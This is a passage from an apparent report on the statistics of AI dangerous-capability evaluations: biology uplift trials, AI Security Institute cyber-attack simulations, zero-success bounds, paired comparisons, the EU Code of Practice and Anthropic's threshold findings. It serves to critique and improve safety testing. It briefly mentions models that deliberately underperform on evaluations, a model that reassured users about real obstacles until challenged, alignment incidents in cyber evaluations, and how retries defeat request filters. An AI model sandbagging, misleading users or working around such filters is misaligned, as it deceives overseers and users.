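Active Site's own account is more careful. It says the intervals are wide and the data give "some confidence" that there was no large effect. However, it gives completion rates of 5% and 7%, followed by a best estimate that uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4. A reader would naturally assume that this range comes from those two rates, but it matches the Bayesian model's interval for the core sequence, which is much narrower than the original interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

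### What the transcripts add

The low completion rates prompted a debate about whether AI had failed to help because laboratory skill comes only with practice or because the models gave poor advice. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND examined the conversation logs and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, focused on choosing the right components from a supplied list, a part of the DNA assembly task that people could do entirely on a computer.

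In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI had requested the correct components, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. However, many had requested several components, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

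Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the practical step "could be as high as 41%". The hedge is needed because people who chose the right components may also have been better at laboratory work. The estimate is based on only 29 people, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

The null finding may depend heavily on one kind of mistake by the models. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had used the right components and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of 16%. The comparison group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This scenario is optimistic.

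The analysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors and handle badly written prompts better. It did not measure uplift with the newer models, and better advice on one step does not guarantee that more people finish. Even so, the 2025 trial can't support a claim that a 2026 model adds no risk, because the newer models have improved at a step where many participants went wrong.

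### The Los Alamos pilot

The example at the start of this report, with three successes among five people against one among five, matches a real result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had two attempts at a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

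| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Later test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The pilot's results could be reported as a tripling or an increase of a third, and neither figure would mean much. The approximate 95% interval for the confirmed-product ratio runs from 0.4 to 5.5, so the pilot excludes almost no margin of practical interest. The ratio after two attempts could not have exceeded 1.67, because three people in the comparison group had finished by then. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which could have hidden part of any benefit from AI.

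Romero-Severson and colleagues are open about most of this. They call the work a pilot and say that it lacked the power to produce significant results. They conclude that the data are consistent with uplift, but the data are also consistent with no uplift.

### Can uplift studies do without formal tests?

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in ability, temperament and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead record in detail where people succeed, what mistakes they make and how they use the AI. In their view, regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

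Detailed observation is valuable because it can reveal problems that completion rates do not. The Los Alamos researchers noticed that an earlier version of the AI system kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Similarly, the completion rates in the larger trial did not show how often people used the wrong components. Observations like these can suggest safeguards, such as having a model refuse to give instructions for particular equipment, and can help researchers design better tasks.

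Variation between people makes larger samples, random assignment and statistical analysis more necessary. When participants differ greatly, a group of five can easily include two or three unusually able people by luck. Without calculating what luck could produce, nobody can tell whether the three successes against one reflect the AI or the people. The outcome can sometimes be measured, as in the Active Site trial, which used laboratory tests with fixed criteria and assessors who did not know which group a sample came from.

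Developers have to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and Anthropic used an uplift trial in such a decision, so the claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer is also doubtful. Even if a researcher declines to test a hypothesis, someone will still act on the result. An interval makes it obvious when a study is too small to support a decision, whereas a description of what ten people did may not.

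The paper gives a rule of thumb instead of a power calculation. The number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which the paper justifies as enough to notice uplift that occurs about 1% of the time.

An attacker's persistence is not directly related to a study's precision, and the rule gives strange results. For an attacker who gives up half the time, it would require only two participants. The suggested 100 people are also too few for the stated purpose, because a success that occurs 1% of the time would not appear in 37% of studies that size. A study would need 299 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, one success with AI and none without it would be weak evidence that the AI had helped.

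The paper recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any benefit is visible. Such tasks work for detecting a large effect, since five successes against none is significant even with groups of five, but they work badly for showing that the effect is small. In the Active Site trial, the low completion rate was the main reason the interval for the ratio was so wide. Researchers who want to rule out a modest increase need a task that a fair number of people can finish without AI.

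The final recommendation is more convincing. Because a full trial is too slow to repeat for each new model, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials, finding the steps where uplift occurs, and turning those steps into tests that researchers can give to any model. They propose that several organisations share the work. The trials would have to be large enough to distinguish uplift from chance at each step, so the plan depends on the statistical precision that the paper otherwise plays down.

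### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects on work that people could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult biology questions with or without language models and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

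If the margin were a doubling, this study would show an increase larger than the margin, because its whole interval is above 2. The interval starts just above 2.62, the upper end of the Active Site trial's interval. The two results are compatible because this study measures correct answers, while the Active Site trial measures completed laboratory work. A person can copy an answer from a model but still has to do the laboratory work by hand. A developer or critic who cited only one of the studies would give a misleading account of what the models can do.

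A large ratio can also come from a low starting point. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most questions wrong. But a rise of 12 percentage points could matter a great deal if the questions covered steps that usually stop people. The post also argues that the only task that directly tested knowledge with both civilian and military uses gave the noisiest results. This is a reason to look at the interval for that task separately, because the average may be a poor guide to the most dangerous questions.

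The models often did better alone than novices did using them. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Leading human experts, who took portions of the test, averaged 22%. The novices therefore got only part of the help the models could give. Measured uplift could rise as novices become better at using models, even if the models do not improve.

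## Bounding risk from capability tests with few tasks or attempts

Developers can run a capability test in days because the model attempts the tasks without human participants. If the model never succeeds, they may report that it lacks the capability. Whether the data support that conclusion depends on how many times the model tried, how varied the tasks were, and how many attempts a real attacker could make.

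### What zero successes allow

Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest success rate that the data do not reject at the 5% level is the one that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to a medical audience in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 and wanted surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations with no complications.

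| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

As with the tumour-free animals in the section on toxicology, a developer needs 299 failures in a row to show that the success rate is below 1%. A model well within that limit can still fail this test. With a true success rate of 0.1%, it would succeed at least once in 299 attempts about 26% of the time. Allowing one success raises the requirement to 473 attempts but lowers that model's chance of failing the test to about 8%. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, as with any sequential design.

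### Retries

Someone who wants to misuse a model can often try again. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k attempts "pass@k".

A run of failures gives a much weaker bound on risk when an attacker can retry. If a model failed all n attempts in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of succeeding at least once in m further attempts is 1 − 0.05^(m/n). After 50 failures, the bound is 5.8% for one attempt, 45% for 10 and 95% for 50. A test without a success therefore puts almost no limit on the chance that an attacker succeeds when making as many attempts as the evaluators did. To show that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5%, evaluators would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

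Retries help an attacker less if a failure can set the attacker back, for example by alerting a network's defenders, or if the attacker cannot tell which attempt worked. They also help less if the model fails for the same reason every time. An average success rate of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance on each attempt at any task, or that it always completes one task in 100 and never completes the others. After 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one success is 63% in the first case and still 1% in the second. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only if they run each task several times and report the results for each task.

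### Three successes in ten, then six

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports results from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that the Institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of 10 attempts. In May the Institute tested a later version of the model, which completed it in six of 10, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

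| Result | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Later version, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The success rate doubled, but the one-sided p-value for the difference is 0.18. There is other evidence, however, that the later version is better. The Institute said that this version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, in three of 10 attempts (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

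The completion counts alone do not establish that Claude Opus 4.6 is less capable than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each had 10 attempts with the same computing budget and never finished. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.105 for zero successes in 10 against three in 10. The true success rate could be as high as 26% for a model that never finished and as low as 9% for one that finished three times.

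Several older models had only five attempts with the full budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A model with a 30% chance of finishing per attempt would fail all five 17% of the time. Two others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, never had more than 10 million tokens per attempt. The Institute found that models kept making progress as the budget grew, and expects that Mythos Preview would have improved further beyond 100 million. Failing this test therefore does not rule out success with a larger budget.

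Counting the steps completed in each attempt gives more information than counting only full completions. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. With 10 attempts each, this six-step difference would be significant in a one-sided test if the standard deviation between attempts were below about 7.7 steps.

Step counts can also show that a model got stuck before reaching the part of a test that measures the ability in question. The April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in an earlier part of the simulation involving ordinary office IT.

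### Why ten attempts are not ten tasks

The intervals above describe only how often each model would finish one simulation, with one set of prompts and tools. For a model's success rate against company networks in general, the independent unit is the network, and the Institute had two simulations. Running The Last Ones another 1,000 times would measure the success rate on it very precisely but add no information about other networks. All the attempts also share any weakness in elicitation, so if the tools are poorly set up, every attempt may fail for the same reason.

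Related questions cause a milder form of this problem. A test may ask five questions about one document, or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads the document will probably get all five wrong. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

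Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent questions. Suppose a model fails all 50 questions in a test with 10 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the test is about as informative as 17 independent questions, and the upper bound on the success rate is about 16% instead of the 5.8% it would be if all 50 questions were independent.

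Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from that result, because answers that are all wrong do not vary. They have to estimate it from other models or an earlier test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether this works. In one example, Qiu used school mathematics problems generated from templates, each of which produced many versions of the same problem. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small language model's score varied between sets.

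| How the 100 problems were chosen | Standard deviation of the score | How often an ordinary 95% interval was right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the last test was much less precise than the first. The correlation between versions of the same problem was about 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates gave about as much precision as 13 independent ones. When Qiu widened the intervals with a correlation estimated from other questions, they contained the right score between 93% and 98% of the time in the three tests that reused templates.

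The problem was smaller for software tasks, where the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Results from a few earlier AI systems were enough to predict this loss of information for a typical new one, so evaluators who reuse a set of tasks could use earlier results to plan for it.

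Qiu's correction worked less well for success within 16 attempts. With 10 templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. That is a drawback for safety testing, because attackers often care about success within several attempts.

### Clustered standard errors

In 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* introduced many AI evaluators to clustered standard errors, the usual way to account for related questions. They add a term for how strongly answers in the same group vary together. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on a mathematics test that repeated each question in several languages.

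Several answers to the same question also form a group, so the paper recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then calculating the standard error from those averages. Repeating questions still reduces the noise in the model's answers. In the paper's example, where question difficulty varies evenly, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the evaluators chose.

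Software now automates some of this. For example, *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models, includes clustered standard errors. But understated standard errors appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation procedures produce standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. In a non-inferiority test, understating the standard error by that much would raise the consumer's risk from 5% to between 16% and 26%.

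### Intervals for small tests

Most evaluators calculate confidence intervals with a normal approximation, which sets the standard error of a success rate p at √[p(1 − p)/n]. If a model fails every task, p is zero and so is the standard error. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed, even if it has failed only 10 times.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with three to 100 questions to see how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate. The normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies in large samples, did badly in small tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulations spread the true rate evenly between 0% and 100%, but dangerous capabilities may have success rates close to zero,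 where the approximation is worse. With a true rate of 5% and 20 questions, the model gets every question wrong 36% of the time, and the interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

| Method | 95% interval for 0 of 10 | 95% interval for 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% |
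| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% |

The exact interval reaches 31% for zero successes, rather than the 26% given earlier, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% beyond each end. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact one is usually wider than it needs to be. The extra width makes a safety claim more cautious, and the developer needs only some additional attempts to offset it.

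Clustered standard errors are also unreliable in small samples, because they depend on the central limit theorem and need a reasonable number of groups. In simulations with few groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave reliable intervals. They note that the normal approximation works well with thousands of questions, but that evaluators often divide a large test into small topics, each of which then needs small-sample methods.

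### Claiming that a new model is no riskier than the last

Developers often compare a new model's score with that of a model they have already released. The non-inferiority test has the same form as in an uplift study, with a margin M on the increase in success rate from the old model to the new one.

Both models should attempt the same tasks, because the comparison is then much more precise. Let n be the number of tasks, b the number that only the new model completes, and c the number that only the old one completes. Tasks that both complete, or both fail, do not affect the difference between the scores. The test is:

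- Difference: d = (b − c) / n
- Standard error: SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n
- Test statistic: z = (M − d) / SE

Suppose the old model completes 120 of 400 tasks and the new model completes 124, a difference of one percentage point. The new model completes 16 tasks that the old one failed and fails 12 that the old one completed.

| | Treating the two scores as separate samples | Pairing the results by task |
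|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Upper end of 90% interval | 6.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Test against a 5-point margin | z = 1.23, p = 0.11 | z = 3.03, p = 0.001 |

The new model passes only in the paired analysis. Without pairing, the developer would need about six times as many tasks for the same precision. Pairing helps this much because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and it would help less if they had different strengths. If each model attempts a task several times, the evaluators should compare the models' average results on each task. With few tasks, they should again avoid the normal approximation, and related tasks still need a correction for grouping.

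Two models can score the same on a small test even if their capabilities differ greatly. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts, as did the earlier version of Mythos Preview. The approximate 90% interval for the difference in their success rates runs from −34 to 34 percentage points, so neither developer could use this result to claim that its model was no more capable than the other.

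Evaluators can also check the comparison itself. *A Calibrated Instrument* detects changes in a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, but its design would suit both. It uses paired questions, equivalence limits fixed in advance, and two checks. The first compares a model with itself, so any apparent difference must be noise. The second is a positive control. For a claim about capability, this could be a model known to be stronger than the old one. If that model also passes as "no more capable", the test is not sensitive enough to clear the new one.

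### Tests that every model passes

That check matters most when a test is very hard or very easy. If the old model completes 97% of the tasks, a new model can score at most three points higher, so no new model can exceed a five-point margin. If both models fail all of 100 extremely difficult tasks, the new model's success rate on those tasks is probably below 3%, which is also within the margin. But the new model could be far better than the old one at easier tasks and still score zero on this test.

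The statistical conclusion is correct in both cases because the difference in scores is small, but the scores no longer reflect the difference in ability. Evaluators should therefore choose tasks that the old model sometimes completes, and add harder ones as models improve. The Decoder reports that the latest models had saturated the AI Security Institute's tests by May 2026. The Institute had already said in April that simulations without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models, and that it planned to build simulations with defences.

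Even a sensitive comparison with the previous model can miss a gradual rise over several releases, as the section on margins explained.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives this kind of comparison a regulatory role. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter's obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

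Under the Code, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
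- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A model that qualifies as similarly safe does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk. The company must still do its own assessment, but the exemption gives it a clear incentive to find that the scores are similar.

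The second condition resembles a non-inferiority test, but it gives no number for the margin and no error rate. It needs some tolerance because, if two models were equally capable, the new one would still score higher on about half of all benchmarks by chance. With 10 independent benchmarks, it would score higher on at least one in about 999 of 1,000 comparisons. But "margin of error" usually means the half-width of a confidence interval, which is larger in a smaller test. A company could read the condition as permission to ignore any increase that is not statistically significant, which would make the exemption easier to get with a small benchmark.

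The word "negligible" counts against that reading, because the margin of error in a test with 10 attempts is not negligible. The Code also requires companies to allow for measurement error in these comparisons with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Companies would most naturally satisfy both requirements by fixing a small margin in advance and showing that the upper end of the confidence interval is below it on every benchmark. The Code does not require this method, so the protection depends on how companies and the EU's AI Office interpret the wording.

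The Code's provisions on rigour are similarly general. Companies must ensure that their main evaluations have "internal validity", meaning results that are as accurate as scientifically possible and free from flaws that could undermine them. The glossary's examples of how to demonstrate this include large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power, but these are only examples, and the Code sets no minimum for any of them. A company could plan a difference test with 80% power, find no significant increase and claim to have covered all three, even though Schuirmann showed that essentially the same rule was unreliable for generic drugs.

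Other parts of the Code address problems that larger samples cannot fix. Companies must use elicitation at least as good as a relevant attacker could manage, and must guard against models that deliberately underperform. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must also apply a safety margin that accounts for possible weak elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. The lightweight benchmarks for the similarity comparison must meet the same evaluation standards, but the Code exempts the quick checks that companies run during development.

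### From a test score to a risk

A bound on a test score does not bound the harm a model could do, because real attacks happen under different conditions. In The Last Ones, nobody defends the network and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so a model may do better there than against a real company. The AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. But an attacker might have more compute, better tools or a human expert to help, and could then do better than the model did in the test. Nobody can tell from the score alone which of these differences matters more.

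Upper bounds can also mislead when they are multiplied together or compared with observed rates, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about both problems. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and a model has failed each of them in 10 separate attempts. The 95% upper bound for each step is 26%, and multiplying the three gives 1.7% for the whole attack. But if all three rates were that high, 30 failures in a row would be very unlikely. Taken together, the failures support a 95% bound of about 0.09%. A comparison is misleading if an evaluator uses the observed rate for a model that succeeded once in 10 attempts but the upper bound for one that never succeeded. The figures are then 10% and 26%, so the model that never succeeded looks more dangerous.

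*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means combining the data with what is already known about the event and using the whole range of plausible rates instead of a single cautious figure. This is better for estimating expected harm, but with few data the answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. After zero successes in 10 attempts, two standard, supposedly neutral sets of assumptions give average success rates of 8.3% and 4.5%. A developer could choose assumptions that make the risk look smaller still, so the upper bound remains useful as a check that depends on fewer judgements.

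Failure is most reassuring when the test is easier than the real attack. If a well-equipped model repeatedly fails an undefended version of a task, it is unlikely to complete the defended version alone. But these failures don't show whether a person working with the model could complete it. Mythos Preview scored zero on Cooling Tower, but someone who knew enough about office IT to get past the point where the model got stuck might have found it useful for the rest of the attack.

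## Deciding and reporting when safety has not been shown

Once an uplift study or capability test is over, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. If it fixed a margin beforehand, there are three possible verdicts:

- The added risk is within the margin, because the upper end of the 90% interval is below it.
- The added risk is beyond the margin, because the lower end of the interval is above it.
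- The added risk is undetermined, because the interval includes the margin.

With a doubling as the margin, the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues falls beyond it, and the Active Site trial is undetermined.

Small studies will usually be inconclusive. Suppose 15 of 120 people complete a task with a model and 12 of 120 complete it with internet search alone, and the margin is a risk ratio of 2. The estimated ratio is 1.25, with a 90% interval from 0.69 to 2.28. The study shows neither that the model is acceptable nor that it is dangerous, so the developer has to decide what to do without knowing which is true.

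### What can follow an undetermined result

The developer can collect more data. If the true ratio is 1.25, a new study would need about 620 people per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling. If the model has no effect, about 320 per group would be enough. A new study is worth running only if the release can wait and the result could change the decision.

A restricted release limits how many people can misuse the model and lets the developer withdraw it later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one way to restrict a release. The two have the same weights, but the public gets Fable 5.1, which blocks risky biology and cyber work. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly.

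Adding safeguards changes the claim from "the model adds little risk" to "the model with its safeguards adds little risk", and the new claim needs its own evidence. In the example, to bring the upper limit down from 2.28 to 2, safeguards would have to keep at least 22% of attackers from getting any help, assuming those attackers then do no better than people without the model. This share should be measured in attackers rather than requests. If a filter catches 90% of requests, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

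Safeguards also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer that loosens its safeguards should check whether its earlier test results still apply.

Finally, the developer can accept the uncertainty and give its reasons. It might argue that even a 2.28-fold increase would add few expected deaths, or that the benefits justify the risk. Either argument could be sound, but the developer should state that it is accepting an unresolved risk, who made that decision, and what evidence would reverse it.

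### Who bears the burden of proof

A developer's rules determine what happens when the evidence is unclear. A rule can require safeguards unless a study rules out an unacceptable increase, or only if a study demonstrates an increase. With a trial as small as Active Site's, the first rule would impose safeguards on a harmless model about 70% of the time, if the largest acceptable increase were a doubling. The second would fail to require safeguards about 64% of the time for a model that doubles the odds of success.

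In 2025 Anthropic followed the first rule for biology, giving Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out the need for them (Anthropic's *System card*, 2025). OpenAI took a similar approach that July with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The company applied its safeguards for high biological capability without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, and in 2026 it extended this approach to cyber capabilities. These were precautionary judgements, so they had no significance level that an outsider could examine.

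It is easier for a developer to be cautious when the safeguards already exist. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are in place. That is reasonable as long as the protections work, but a developer will then find it harder to say "we cannot rule it out" when the next step would be a delay or a new and expensive safeguard.

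Anthropic also changed its policy in February 2026 to put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single threshold leaves out, but it has no fixed null hypothesis, so readers cannot tell which result would have changed the decision. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research since the previous report.

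### The finding that a threshold was not crossed

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need for a novel weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

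| Model and threshold | Conclusion | How Anthropic expressed its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Treated as possibly crossed | "Unable to rule out" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-1 | Treated as crossed | "Difficult to say with full confidence" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-2 | Not crossed | "Some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5, CB-2 | Not crossed | Differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 |

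The conclusion about Opus 5.5 depends heavily on the one about Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic gives more detail. Experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. Reviewers also found that it seldom produced new ideas, made errors of scale, and reassured users about real obstacles until challenged.

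These are relevant weaknesses, but the ratings alone do not show how likely the panel was to miss a model that had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could estimate that by having the panel rate advice from world-leading specialists without knowing its source. If the specialists rarely received a 4 either, the absence of 4s would be weak evidence that the model was below the threshold.

Another exercise gave more worrying results. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The group that ran the exercise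 concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference would exaggerate the danger here. With two specialist teams and three others, a rank test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.10 even if both specialist teams beat all the others, so the exercise could not have found a significant advantage for specialists. The failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that the model can replace them.

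Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. This is a claim that two models are similar, so it needs a margin and enough data to rule out a larger difference. Small differences in scores can mislead. Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the updated version of Anthropic's virology test (0.59 versus 0.55) but lower on the older version (0.56 versus 0.59).

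Anthropic had already based risk conclusions on comparisons with other models. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 based its overall conclusion on the model not advancing beyond the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the very low alignment risk (the risk from a model's own harmful behaviour) of Claude Fable 5, which was at least as capable overall. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cyber evaluations. Any error in the assessment of an earlier model carries over to conclusions that rely on it.

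The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the logic of the July comparison but objects that every model now does so well on the autonomy tests that Anthropic has to rely on impressions. Outside testing helps only with the risks it covers. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days to study whether the model would speed up AI research, and did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

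Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models despite finding the threshold "not crossed", which reduces the harm if that finding is wrong. It also explicitly used the third verdict, inconclusive, for a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. That model scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation, but the test was saturated and used simulated people as targets. The simulated targets are a good reason for doubt, but saturation is a weaker one, because a score near the top of a test does not suggest that the model is below the threshold.

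### The MIT proposal

In January 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed statistical rules for uplift studies. They had reviewed nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, of which four gave no sample size and only one shared its data. They measure uplift as a ratio, U, and make five recommendations:

- Plan the sample size around the smallest effect of safety concern, such as U = 5.
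- Aim for at least 95% power at a significance level of 5%.
- Correct leniently for multiple comparisons, and publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values.
- Follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test.
- Register the study in advance with a national AI safety institute, which would review the methods and keep sensitive details confidential.

A study that meets the first two recommendations has at most a 5% chance of missing an effect large enough to matter, compared with the conventional 20%. Those recommendations conflict with the 0.005 threshold in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which is better suited to claims that AI has a new benefit than to checks for danger.

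A sample large enough for the difference test may be too small for the equivalence test. At the Active Site trial's baseline rate of 6.6%, about 44 people per group would give 95% power to detect a fivefold increase in a one-sided test. If the model had no effect, a one-sided equivalence test (a non-inferiority test) on the ratio would exclude a fivefold increase only about 63% of the time with that sample. Raising that to 95% would take about 118 people per group. A developer who hopes to claim safety should therefore base the sample size on the equivalence test.

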